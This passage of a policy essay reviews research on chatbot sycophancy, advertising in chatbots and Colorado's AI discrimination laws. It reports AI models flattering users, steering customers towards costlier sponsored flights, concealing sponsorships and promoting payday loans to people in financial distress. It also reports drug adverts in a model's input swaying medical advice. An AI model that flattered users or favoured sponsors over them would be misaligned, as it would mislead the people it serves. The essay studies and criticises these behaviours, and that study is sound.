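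Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or a critical one. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies higher, trusted it more and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would use it again.

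These effects come from comparing a chatbot that endorsed people's actions with one that disapproved of them. The experiments had no control group without advice, so they can't show whether the flattering chatbot made people more stubborn than they would have been alone. The critical chatbot may have caused much of the difference by making people more apologetic. All the participants were American, and the study measured what they intended to do, not what they did.

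*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did include a group without a chatbot, and its results are more reassuring. About 1,500 people made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the choice with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The chatbots were sycophantic, since 62 per cent of the considerations they raised supported the user's leaning. Even so, among people who had leaned in opposite directions, those who used a chatbot ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who did not. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82 per cent had predicted that chatbot users would move further apart.

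The most likely explanation is that even slanted advice contained useful information, and people partly allowed for the slant. When the researchers told the chatbots to be more sycophantic, the share of supporting considerations rose to 77 per cent and most of the benefit disappeared. Flattery therefore made the advice less useful, although people did no worse than they would have without a chatbot.

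In a quarrel with a friend, unlike in an investment choice, the useful information is often the other person's point of view. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies were less likely to mention it, so chatbots may help people with many ordinary decisions and still make personal conflicts worse.

### Newer models

Sycophancy now varies widely between models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 3,298 messages designed to tempt a model into agreeing when it shouldn't. Depending on the model, they did so between 0.18 and 47.88 per cent of the time. The lowest rate suggests that developers can nearly eliminate the problem, at least on this test. Companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

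The models wrongly agreed most often with users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement. On average, they did so for 34 per cent of these users' messages, compared with 14 per cent of messages from the most open-minded users.

Giving the models information about the user also made them more sycophantic. When the researchers put a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average. All 14 models showed an increase, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect. The users were invented, so the results don't show how often this happens in real conversations. But they are a reason for caution about chatbots that store information about their users, and OpenAI reported in 2025 that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse.

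Conlon and Schwardmann sent standard messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time. There was no sign that companies were competing to produce the most flattering chatbot.

### Profit or mistake?

There is no public proof that OpenAI deliberately made ChatGPT flattering to earn more money. Its published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, and it started withdrawing the update four days after the release began. The quick withdrawal is only weak evidence of good motives, since public ridicule is also bad for business. Both accounts of what happened come from OpenAI, which had reason to present the episode as an honest mistake, so internal messages would be better evidence.

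The evidence is much stronger that OpenAI relied on measures that tend to rise with revenue. People who like a chatbot's replies are more likely to come back, and returning users are more likely to subscribe. Thumbs-up ratings influenced the training, and ratings and usage then influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI could count approval within days but would have needed much longer to find out whether ChatGPT's advice had damaged someone's marriage or finances.

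OpenAI also made plain errors. It had no release test for sycophancy, although Sharma and colleagues had published tests for it in 2023 and run them on OpenAI's models. It overruled testers whose job was to notice problems that didn't show up in the metrics.

Flattery can arise even when training doesn't use users' ratings or commercial measures. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked an AI model to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and empathy. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views" and penalised those that "challenge the user's position". The researchers then trained small models with these instructions or with opposite ones. Models trained with the original instructions wrongly agreed with users 39.9 per cent of the time, compared with 36.9 per cent for those trained with the opposite ones. The effect is small, and the researchers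 had chosen values that seemed likely to produce it, but it shows that training models on well-intentioned values can also encourage sycophancy.

The update looks like an error that commercial metrics made easier to commit and harder to notice. A charity that judged its work by users' ratings might have made the same mistake, but it would have had less reason to trust those ratings over its own testers.

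Cheng and colleagues argue that market forces are unlikely to fix sycophancy, because people prefer flattering chatbots. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people enjoyed a chatbot less and considered it less useful when it was made even more sycophantic. Both can be true if people like some flattery but dislike a lot of it. Competition would then discourage extreme cases like the April update, but still leave chatbots somewhat more agreeable than is good for their users.

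### Tests, lawsuits and new rules

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release. It published the results of sycophancy tests with GPT-5 in August 2025, so it carried out at least part of the plan. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a poor result would stop a profitable release.

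Release tests would probably catch another update that flatters everyone. They are less likely to catch a model that behaves badly with a few vulnerable people, as in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, or one that gradually gives in during a long conversation. Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators could require independent audits of model behaviour before release. These audits would need to test the model separately with different kinds of users.

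Yang and colleagues mention lawsuits against OpenAI over cases that include reinforced delusions, a teenager's suicide and a murder-suicide. In one of the best-known cases, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued in California in August 2025, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death. Raine died two weeks before the April update, so it cannot have contributed, but if the allegations are true, the earlier version that OpenAI restored was also dangerous.

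Plaintiffs in such cases have to show that the chatbot's replies contributed to the harm, which is difficult because many people who confide in a chatbot were already in distress. But internal documents disclosed in a lawsuit might reveal what the company knew about the risks and how much engagement mattered in its decisions.

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, has been in force since January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Companies must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a child, they must also tell the child that the chatbot is an AI and regularly suggest taking a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.

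The law deals with some of the worst possible consequences of sycophancy but does not forbid sycophancy itself. A company can comply and still train its chatbot on users' approval. Reminding teenagers to take a break every few hours also does little about bad advice they get before the first reminder.

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The commission used its power to study an industry, so the inquiry cannot itself lead to a fine. The question about engagement is still useful, because the answers could show whether companies reward their staff for keeping people talking or train their models to do it.

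### Letting users choose warmth

A reasonable reply is that adults should be able to choose a warm and encouraging chatbot. A grieving person may want comfort more than analysis, and a nervous student doesn't need a list of weaknesses the night before an exam. Yang and colleagues note that some users had come to depend on GPT-4o and objected to losing it. After the April update, OpenAI said it would let people choose between several personalities, because no single default could suit everyone.

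Warmth and sycophancy are different, however. A friend can be kind and still tell you that you owe someone an apology. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of the replies separately from their content. Endorsing people's actions affected whether they thought they were in the right, but a warm, human-like tone had no significant effect. Companies could therefore make chatbots friendly without making them sycophantic.

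That may be harder to achieve in training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2026 study in Nature by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. A developer that offers a warm personality should test it separately, because a good result for the default personality doesn't show that the warm one is safe.

The argument from choice is weaker when people don't recognise the flattery. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described the flattering chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". They thought they were getting both comfort and accuracy, so they had not chosen one over the other. Flattery can also harm other people. If a chatbot persuades someone not to apologise to a friend who deserves it, the friend is worse off and had no say in which personality the user picked.

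## Advertising in chatbots

Users' approval of ChatGPT earns OpenAI money only indirectly, by keeping people using it. Since February 2026 the company has also sold adverts in ChatGPT. *Advertising Will Change AI*, an article from the Canadian law clinic CIPPIC, describes the advertiser as a second customer whose interests compete with the user's.

How much this threatens the quality of advice depends on how the money reaches the answer. There are four main routes:

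- An advert beside the answer: the company shows a labelled advert near a reply that the advertiser had no part in.
- Paid text in what the model reads: someone pays for an advert or article, and the model uses it as source material.
- An instruction to favour sponsors: the company running the chatbot tells the model, out of the user's sight, to promote certain products.
- Training on revenue: the developer rewards replies that lead to clicks or sales, much as OpenAI once rewarded replies that users liked.

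The Reuters Institute's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots* ranks advert formats from obvious to hidden, with ChatGPT's at the obvious end. Training a model to increase revenue would be at the hidden end. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* points out that users can't check whether a developer has tuned replies to favour a product, because they can't see the training data.

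### Adverts in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), logged-in adults see them on the free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan, but not on more expensive plans. Free users can opt out if they accept fewer messages a day.

OpenAI matches adverts in ChatGPT to the topic of the conversation, and may also use past chats and the user's earlier reactions to adverts. Someone asking for recipes might see an advert for a meal kit. Advertisers learn how many people saw or clicked their adverts but cannot read the conversations. OpenAI labels the adverts, places them apart from the reply and promises that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you."

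By 11 August ChatGPT's adverts had reached Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. By the end of that month they were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October the company added 26 countries, for a total of 89, and said that over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns (OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*). The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* puts the total number of countries at 83.

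OpenAI has loosened its advertising rules as the business has grown. At first it kept adverts away from sensitive or regulated topics such as health and politics. In August it allowed some health and finance adverts, and *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) counts four rule changes since March. OpenAI had said from the start that it would expand as its safeguards improved, so it did not break a promise, but users who relied on the original limits had no say in the change.

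In most campaigns, advertisers now pay for clicks or aim for results such as purchases, so OpenAI earns more when conversations lead to sales. It added a more visual format in October, described in its *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), and plans to explore "more native ways" for businesses to reach users. It has not said what that means, but in publishing, a native advert resembles the content around it.

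### What outsiders have measured

*ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries* (Kitson, 2026) reports a test in which the marketing firm SE Ranking sent ChatGPT 50,000 prompts in 20 categories. Adverts appeared on 25 to 30 per cent of commercial queries, about as often as in Google's AI Mode.

In *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, written for Brookings, an American think tank, Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) discuss a more detailed audit, which examined who sees the adverts. They and Ro Encarnación created 91 simulated accounts to represent people of different incomes and racial groups. The accounts held more than 127,000 conversations and received 3,602 adverts from 191 advertisers, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*.

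Accounts associated with lower incomes were more likely to receive adverts. The odds fell by 2% for each extra $1,000 of median household income. If this pattern holds across the whole range, the odds for an area $50,000 richer would be a little over a third as high (0.98⁵⁰). There was no significant difference by race, though the sample was too small to rule one out.

The audit can't show what caused the income pattern. Advertisers may have targeted some places more than others, or the simulated conversations may have differed. As with Facebook's job adverts, the pattern could have arisen without anyone intending it. The gap among real users is probably wider, because richer people can more easily afford a plan without adverts.

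The researchers also found that the adverts were clearly separate from the replies, as OpenAI says, but this does not show that the replies are independent of advertising. One test would be to ask the same shopping questions from free accounts that accept adverts and free accounts that have opted out, then count how often each advertiser's brand appears in the replies. If the counts differed, adverts would probably be influencing the replies. Equal counts would be reassuring, but they would not rule out commercial influence on training, since both groups of accounts presumably use the same model. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

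### Anthropic's promise

Microsoft and Google also sell adverts in their AI products, but Anthropic has chosen not to. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) summarises Anthropic's commitment that its chatbot, Claude, will show no sponsored links beside conversations, that advertisers will not influence Claude's replies, and that the replies will not include product placements that users did not ask for.

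Anthropic's no-advertising policy removes the advertiser as a second customer, but the company could reverse it. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* expects it to, arguing that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also changed his mind about adverts, and that companies often attract users with an advert-free product and add adverts later. These precedents are a reason to doubt that the policy will last, but they are of little help in predicting whether or when Anthropic would change it.

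### Telling a model to favour sponsors

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how models respond when a company asks them to promote its sponsors. They asked 23 models from seven families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, to prioritise certain airlines on a flight-booking site. They worded this as a suggestion, so each model could still put the customer first.

In the main test, a customer asked for a recommendation and the model had two flights to choose from. The sponsored one cost nearly twice as much. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning level and type of customer, and picked the sponsoring airlines at random each time so that a famous brand could not skew the results.

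The flight test covers one of seven conflicts of interest that the researchers identified. The table lists them all with the main results.

| Situation | What would favour the company | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two similar products, one sponsored | Recommending the expensive sponsored one | 18 of 23 models did so more than half the time |
| The user asks for an unsponsored product | Interrupting with a sponsored alternative | Every model did this at least sometimes; Grok 4.1 Fast always did |
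| The model describes both products | Lying about the sponsored one or overpraising it | No false facts; Grok 4.1 Fast described it more favourably in 93–97% of cases |
| Knowing about the sponsorship might put the user off | Not disclosing it | 65% of the time on average |
| The sponsored product has a flaw, here its price | Hiding the flaw | 21% of the time on average |
| The model can do the task itself | Sending the user to a paid service | All solved the maths problem set; Grok 4.1 Fast also advertised a study service in 47% of replies, GPT-5.1 in none |
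| The sponsor's service is harmful | Recommending it | Every model tested but Claude 4.5 Opus did so more than 60% of the time |

The figures for praise and concealment count only replies in which the model mentioned the sponsored flight.

In the main flight test, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the expensive flight 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for GPT-5.1, 37 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and 28 per cent for Claude 4.5 Opus.

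A model that did well on one conflict could do badly on another, so a single test of honesty about adverts would miss a lot. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never promoted the harmful service, but when it mentioned a sponsored flight, it failed to disclose the sponsorship at least 95 per cent of the time. Grok 4.1 Fast promoted sponsors most strongly, but with reasoning switched on it concealed the sponsorship in only 35 to 38 per cent of cases.

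The harmful service was a payday loan, a short-term loan at very high cost. The customer described serious money troubles, and the instruction was to promote the lenders only when "necessary for the user's benefit". A model that considered this condition could have declined, as Claude 4.5 Opus did in at least 99 per cent of trials.

Wu and colleagues told the models to favour sponsors, so their study shows what could happen if OpenAI or any other company did the same, including the travel and shopping sites that already run their own chatbots. It does not show that sponsors can buy favourable answers from ChatGPT. OpenAI says it does not tell ChatGPT to favour sponsors.

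### Would the results hold up?

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the tests on ten models with downloadable weights and two from OpenAI. The ten recommended the sponsored flight 47 per cent of the time on average, and the OpenAI models 53 per cent. The behaviour is not limited to a few companies.

The exact percentages are less reliable, because both studies used an AI model to classify the replies and the choice of model affected the results. When Maier and colleagues used three models to classify the same replies, the share of sponsored recommendations was 47, 65 or 71 per cent, depending on the model. Two of the models classified about a third of replies as containing undisclosed sponsorship, and the other only 5 per cent.

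The payday-loan result also recurred, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o apparently promoting the loans in all 200 trials. But the researchers counted any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase like "payday loan", so a warning against such loans would count as a promotion. They checked 30 replies by hand and concluded that this inflated the figure by less than 2 per cent. Thirty replies are too few to show that, because even if none of them was a warning, the true share of warnings could be as high as 10 per cent. Most of the effect is probably real, but the method can't establish that the models promoted the loans every time.

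### Richer customers got worse advice

On average, the models in the original study recommended the expensive flight to 64.1 per cent of customers whose job or other details suggested they were well off, and to 48.6 per cent of those who seemed poor. Gemini 3 Pro never recommended it to poorer customers, whereas Claude 4.5 Opus treated the two groups almost alike. Letting models reason before they answered widened the gap, mainly because the rate for richer customers rose by 17.5 percentage points.

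To separate the customer's interests from the company's, Wu and colleagues stated the customer's wealth and the site's commission, then fitted this model:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheaper price − sponsored price) ÷ wealth + γ × commission earned.

Here α is the model's baseline tendency, β its sensitivity to the customer's loss and γ its sensitivity to the company's gain. The formula divides by wealth because an extra $600 is 30 per cent of a customer's wealth if they have $2,000, but only 0.3 per cent if they have $200,000.

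Most models had a high baseline and responded more consistently to the customer's wealth than to the commission. Maier and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-3.5. The table shows the percentage of the time GPT-3.5 recommended the sponsored flight.

| Commission | Customer has $500 | $5,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15 | 71 | 78 | 93 |
| 10% | 10 | 70 | 84 | 88 |
| 20% | 10 | 71 | 82 | 90 |

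Raising the commission from 1 to 20 per cent, which increases the site's earnings on a $1,300 ticket from $13 to $260, made almost no difference. The instruction to favour sponsors seems to matter much more than how much the company would earn.

When the flights are otherwise similar, a rich traveller gets nothing for the $600, though one could defend the wealth pattern on the grounds that they barely notice the money. Wu and colleagues add that people might start pretending to be poor to get better advice. But poorer customers did not always get better advice. When they could afford neither flight, Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning still recommended the expensive one 93 per cent of the time.

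### Changing the instructions

A second instruction might counteract one that steers a model towards sponsors. Wu and colleagues told the models to act only for the customer, only for the company, or for both equally. Most models moved in the intended direction, but many stopped well short of putting the customer first. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90 per cent of the time even when told to serve only the customer. Wu and colleagues do not explain why. A booking site that tells its model to put the customer first needs to check whether the instruction works.

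Customers can also add their own instructions. Maier and colleagues tried four short requests on the ten downloadable models. The most effective asked for a neutral table of all the flights, followed by the cheapest acceptable one. It cut the share of sponsored recommendations from 46.9 to 1.0 per cent, and to zero on the two OpenAI models.

The researchers conclude that teaching people to ask for comparisons would be an inexpensive and powerful protection. However, their request also told the model to choose the cheapest flight, so it is not surprising that the model did. A request to disregard any instruction to favour sponsors cut the rate to 3.7 per cent without mentioning price, but a customer would have to suspect that such an instruction existed to make it. Neither request helps much when the customer doesn't know which quality to compare or, as Maier and colleagues acknowledge, when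 someone desperate for cash is considering a payday loan.

### Adverts that the model reads

An advert can change a model's answer even if nobody tells the model to promote anything. In *Ad-verse Effects*, published in The Lancet Digital Health in November 2026, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York gave 12 models 33 medical cases written by doctors. They presented each case either alone or just after a real, clearly labelled drug advert. Shryock (2026) reports in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* that the models chose the advertised drug in 35 per cent of replies without the advert and 47.6 per cent with it. In four cases, the advert raised the rate from 0 to 100 per cent.

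The new choice was often as medically sound as the old one, and the adverts did not clearly increase recommendations of unsuitable drugs or unproven supplements. That limits the danger to patients but also makes the influence harder to notice. Only 29.9 per cent of a sample of written replies mentioned the advert. Even a good advertised drug may cost far more than an equally good alternative. The study did not measure prescriptions, costs or patients' health.

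The test does not show that ChatGPT's adverts work this way, because the researchers put the advert directly into the model's input. OpenAI could avoid the problem by keeping adverts out of ChatGPT's input, including later in the same conversation. Doing so matters more now that the company accepts some health adverts.

Chatbots that search the web can also read paid material that has not gone through any advertising department. Businesses now pay for "generative engine optimisation", the practice of getting a product into the pages that AI assistants use. For *GEOHunter* (2026), researchers ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a firm that sells this service, then traced the accounts that published them to find more of the seller's network. They had to buy articles because they could not otherwise be certain which ones were paid for. Chatbots and readers who follow their links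 have the same difficulty identifying paid articles.

Labels on adverts may not warn people who use AI agents, which carry out tasks such as shopping with little supervision. These agents often get information and tools through servers that use a standard called MCP (Model Context Protocol). *Ads for Agents* (2026) surveyed public MCP servers and analysed 76 software packages that contained adverts. The researchers let no language model act on the text they collected, because such text can contain hidden instructions. An ordinary agent does act on what it reads. If it books a hotel after reading a labelled advert, its owner may see only the booking and not the label.

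### Do adverts pay for free access?

The main argument for adverts is that they pay for a service many people could not otherwise afford. OpenAI says they help keep ChatGPT free for more than a billion weekly users. At the end of August, however, advertising revenue of $1 billion a year came to about a dollar per weekly user.

OpenAI may struggle to raise that figure without making adverts more persuasive. *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a ChatGPT click would have to cost about $0.26 to give advertisers the return they get from Google, but one known advertiser paid $1.72. One account is weak evidence, and OpenAI cites another advertiser that earned three times what it spent. But if typical returns are closer to Rijo's figures, advertisers will eventually demand lower prices or better results.

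Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, built an economic model of who gains and who loses. A monopoly chatbot company chooses the quality, advertising and price of each plan. Each user gets

benefit = θ × q × (1 − δα) − price,

where θ is how much the user values quality, q is the quality supplied, α is the amount of advertising (from 0 to 1) and δ is the share of quality that full advertising destroys, for example by making answers less trustworthy. The company also earns more from each advert when its chatbot is better.

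The table applies their formulas to an invented case in which full advertising halves the chatbot's usefulness (δ = 0.5). Advertising returns are 0.2 per unit of quality and 0.1 regardless of quality. Quality and benefit are in points, on a scale where the best service scores 100.

| Value user places on quality (θ) | Useful quality, no adverts | Useful quality, adverts allowed | Benefit, no adverts | Benefit, adverts allowed |
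|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 15 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 43 | 9.0 | 6.9 |
| 0.9 | 80 | 80 | 16.0 | 13.5 |

Without adverts, the user at 0.5 gets nothing. Some customers on expensive plans would switch to a plan cheap enough for that user, so the company doesn't offer one. Advertising revenue makes the plan worth offering. The user at 0.6 gets a less useful chatbot but pays so much less that they are better off.

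The user at 0.9 sees no adverts and gets the same service as before, but pays 58.5 points instead of 56. The adverts make the middle plans worse, so this user has less reason to switch to one, and the company can charge them more to stay. Adverts can therefore raise prices even for people who never see them. If users are spread evenly across all values of θ, their total benefit falls by about 8 per cent in this example, although access widens.

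Limiting adverts makes the cheaper plans more useful, which also forces the company to offer premium users a better deal. But it removes some of the revenue that pays for those cheaper plans. Ji and colleagues show that in some settings a moderate cap is better for users as a whole than either a ban or no limit. In the example above, a ban would be better for users than unlimited advertising.

The right policy therefore depends on numbers that nobody has measured well, especially how much adverts reduce a chatbot's usefulness. The model also assumes a monopoly, and competition would probably hold down the price of the premium plan. The model supports the claim that adverts can widen access, but it doesn't show which cap a regulator should choose.

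### Keeping answers independent

Labels are the simplest protection, but they work better for adverts that are separate from the answer than for those inside it. In a 2024 experiment, Brian Tang and colleagues had 179 people use a chatbot with no adverts, labelled adverts or unlabelled adverts woven into its replies. Participants had trouble spotting the adverts and rated the replies with unlabelled ones more highly. When they found out, they considered the practice manipulative. Ji and colleagues cite an experiment in which disclosing an advert made people trust the AI less, which gives companies a reason to make labels inconspicuous.

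Separating the advertising system from the answering system would go further. The model would never read the adverts or receive instructions about sponsors, and OpenAI would not use clicks or sales to train it or to decide which version to release. OpenAI's promise of independence seems to imply most of this, but the company has not published enough detail for outsiders to confirm it. In March it reported that adverts had not affected its measures of consumer trust. Those measures can't show whether adverts have affected the answers, since people may keep trusting answers that have got worse, as they did with flattering ones.

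Independent tests could check the promise. The Mount Sinai researchers suggest asking the same questions with and without promotional material, which should reveal whether adverts affect replies. Training on revenue would be harder to detect. An auditor could compare how often a model recommends a brand before and after that brand starts advertising, but changes in products, reviews or the model could also explain a difference. The developer's training records would be much better evidence. *Advertising in AI systems* (Wu and Bao, 2025) notes that chatbot output is personalised and lacks clear provenance, so one user's conversation reveals little about what the company is doing.

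American law already covers some of the worst conduct. The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive practices, and the agency does not have to prove intent. In 2020 it brought a case against LendEDU, a financial comparison website, over rankings that looked objective but depended on payment. A chatbot that secretly ranks flights by commission would be doing much the same. Wu and colleagues argue that both the developers and the websites that use their models should be accountable, which makes sense because the websites write the instructions.

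Under deception law, however, a company can disclose that an airline is a sponsor and still recommend its flight at twice the price of an alternative. A duty of loyalty would forbid this by requiring the company to put users' interests ahead of its own when it gives advice, roughly as a lawyer must for a client. The law professors Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed such a duty in 2021 for companies that people trust with their data.

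Lina Khan and David Pozen had already objected to a similar idea in 2019, arguing that a company can't be loyal to its users if its profits depend on advertising to them and its directors answer to shareholders. That objection is strong against a general duty for a whole company but weaker against a narrow rule for recommendations, such as a ban on recommending a sponsored product over one the system rates as better for the user. Even a narrow rule would be hard to apply when products differ in many ways and nobody knows exactly what the user wants.

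Congress has so far concentrated on children. In 2026 Senator Edward Markey questioned seven AI companies about their advertising safeguards and introduced the Youth AI Privacy Act, which would ban chatbot adverts to minors. OpenAI says it already withholds adverts from users who say they are under 18 and from those it predicts are under 18. The bill would make this a legal duty for OpenAI and its competitors, but adults would still have to rely on the companies' promises and on laws against deception.

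## Anti-discrimination laws for AI: Colorado and the European Union

Most of the laws described so far cover one kind of decision, such as hiring in New York City or nursing care under Medicare. Colorado and the European Union passed laws that cover many kinds of important decisions and require companies to look for discrimination before anyone complains. Both postponed these requirements before they took effect, and Colorado later repealed most of them.

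### Colorado's 2024 act

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI that made "consequential decisions" or was a substantial factor in making them. These were decisions about education, jobs, loans, housing, insurance, health care, legal services and essential government services.

Developers and deployers both had to use reasonable care, a standard from negligence law, to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, including unlawful disparate impact. A company that tested its system sensibly and still missed a bias would not necessarily have broken the act. If a company followed the act's detailed requirements, a court would presume that it had used reasonable care, though the state's attorney general could try to prove otherwise.

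Most of the detailed requirements applied to deployers. They had to complete an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of a major change to the system. Each assessment had to describe the system's purpose, data and performance, analyse the risks of discrimination, and explain what the deployer had done about them. A deployer that discovered discrimination had 90 days to report it to the attorney general.

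People had a right to know beforehand that AI would help decide their case. If the decision went against them, the deployer had to explain the main reasons, let them correct wrong data, and let them appeal, with human review where technically feasible.

The act did not specify how to measure discrimination. The bank in the first section, which looked fair by one measure and unfair by another, could not have known from the text whether it had used reasonable care. Companies that called the act vague had a point, although the attorney general had the power to clarify many of its requirements by rule.

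### Lobbying and delay

Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 with reservations and urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" it before it took effect in February 2026, as National Law Review reports.

The Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce and the Colorado AFL-CIO, the state's union federation, both testified against Colorado's AI bill in 2024, according to minutes published by the Colorado General Assembly. A year later, the union federation defended the act, joining Consumer Reports and two other groups in a brief that warned that delay or major changes would hurt consumers and workers, according to IAPP's *Colorado AI Act faces potential changes in special legislative session*.

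Industry's main argument against the act was its cost. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes concerns that it would burden companies with customers or employees in the state and drive technology companies away. Some prominent Democrats also wanted more time. Senator Michael Bennet and two members of the US House were among those who signed a 2025 letter, quoted in Kiowa County Press' *Lawmakers make no revisions to Colorado artificial intelligence law*, asking for a delay until January 2027.

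In August 2025 Polis called a special session of the legislature. More than 100 companies and organisations had hired roughly 150 lobbyists to influence the bill, according to an Axios Denver analysis of state records cited in Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act*. Amazon and large health-care companies hired several each. Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic senator who had sponsored the 2024 act, proposed making developers and deployers liable for harm and discrimination. *The big winner of the special session* (Bzdek, 2025) recounts how he struck a series of compromises that collapsed within hours. Lawmakers settled for postponing the act to 30 June 2026.

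*In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power* (Oduro, 2025) argued that the delay gave the industry another legislative session to weaken or repeal the act.

### The federal government joins a lawsuit

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. In the order, Trump also criticised Colorado's act by name. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the order's effect depended largely on the task force's success in court.

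Elon Musk's xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. According to PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026), the federal government had never before directly joined a lawsuit against a state AI law.

The department made two constitutional arguments. The first, quoted in Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*, is that a duty to prevent unequal outcomes "effectively requires" companies to use race, sex and religion when they build models. The argument goes too far, because a better label can reduce a disparity without using race, as it did for the hospital score. Developers need data on race to test for a racial disparity, but the system doesn't need it to make decisions.

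The stronger argument concerned the act's definition of discrimination, which left out systems used solely to widen a pool of applicants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The Justice Department (2026) objected that this permitted some kinds of discrimination and forbade others.

No court ruled on either argument. Cole, in *Trump’s DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law*, reports that on the day the federal government joined the case, Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, agreed not to enforce the act for the time being, and that the judge approved the agreement within hours. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, instead describes a restraining order that the court issued three days later. The legislature replaced the act before it took effect.

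The executive order had less visible results elsewhere. The Commerce Department had still not published its review of state laws when Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) summarised the case.

### What the 2026 act keeps

Rodriguez introduced the replacement on 1 May 2026. It passed the Senate by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

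Some descriptions of the new act are wrong, including Mills's claim that it requires reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) contains no such duty.

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Developers and deployers | No |
| Impact assessments | Every year and after major changes | No |
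| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | No |
| Information from developer to deployer | Included how the developer tested for discrimination | Intended uses, types of training data, known limits and instructions |
| Notice before a decision | Directly to the person, where possible | A prominent public notice or link is enough |
| Explanation after an unfavourable decision | Main reasons and the AI's role | A description of the decision and the AI's role, within 30 days |
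| Correcting personal data | Yes | Yes, but not scores, predictions or opinions |
| Human review | Where technically feasible | Where "commercially reasonable" |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |

The 60-day period to fix a violation does not apply to companies that break the act knowingly or repeatedly, and the provision expires in 2030. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one employee's time.

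The new act is stricter in a few respects. It defines human review as review by a trained person who has the authority to change the decision, looks at the underlying evidence and "does not default to the system output". That is sensible given the evidence described earlier, in which doctors and recruiters mostly went along with biased software. The act also has no exemption for small companies, whereas the 2024 act let many deployers with fewer than 50 employees skip impact assessments.

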